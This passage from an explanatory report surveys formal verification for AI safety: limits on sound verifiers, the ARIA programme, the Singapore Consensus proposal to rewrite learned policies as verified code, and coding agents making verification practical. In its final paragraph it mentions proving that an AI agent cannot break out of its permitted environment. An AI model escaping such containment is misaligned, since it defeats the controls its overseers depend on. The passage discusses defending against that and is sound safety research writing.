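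*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) argues on mathematical grounds that any sound verifier has a limit on the complexity of the cases it can certify, however much computing power it has. A sound verifier still never approves an unsafe system, and engineers can respond to the limit by building simpler systems, which would again favour short programs and small networks over large models.

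Progress towards guarantees for the most capable systems has been slow. *Affirmative safety* (2024) found few examples of formal safety guarantees for frontier AI. Britain's research agency ARIA put £59 million into a programme led by Dalrymple on such guarantees, but it is unclear whether any fielded system yet depends on its results. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) includes guaranteed safety by design, but notes that suitable world models are still hard to build.

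The Singapore document also describes how researchers could turn a learned policy into explicit software by extracting the method the network has learned and rewriting it as formally verified code. The document gives the example of a physicist who could write a program for steering a rocket but not for recognising their own mother. If the approach works, it will probably work first for steering and route planning, where hand-written alternatives already exist, and last for target recognition.

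Verifying software has always required scarce specialists and a great deal of labour, but AI may reduce the need for both. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) predicts that coding agents will make verification practical for many more components. It proposes verifying security properties of AI systems and the infrastructure around them, such as whether an agent can break out of its permitted environment. Those properties are much easier to specify than "attack only lawful targets", and proving them would limit what a learned policy can do even if nobody can tell what it is aiming for.
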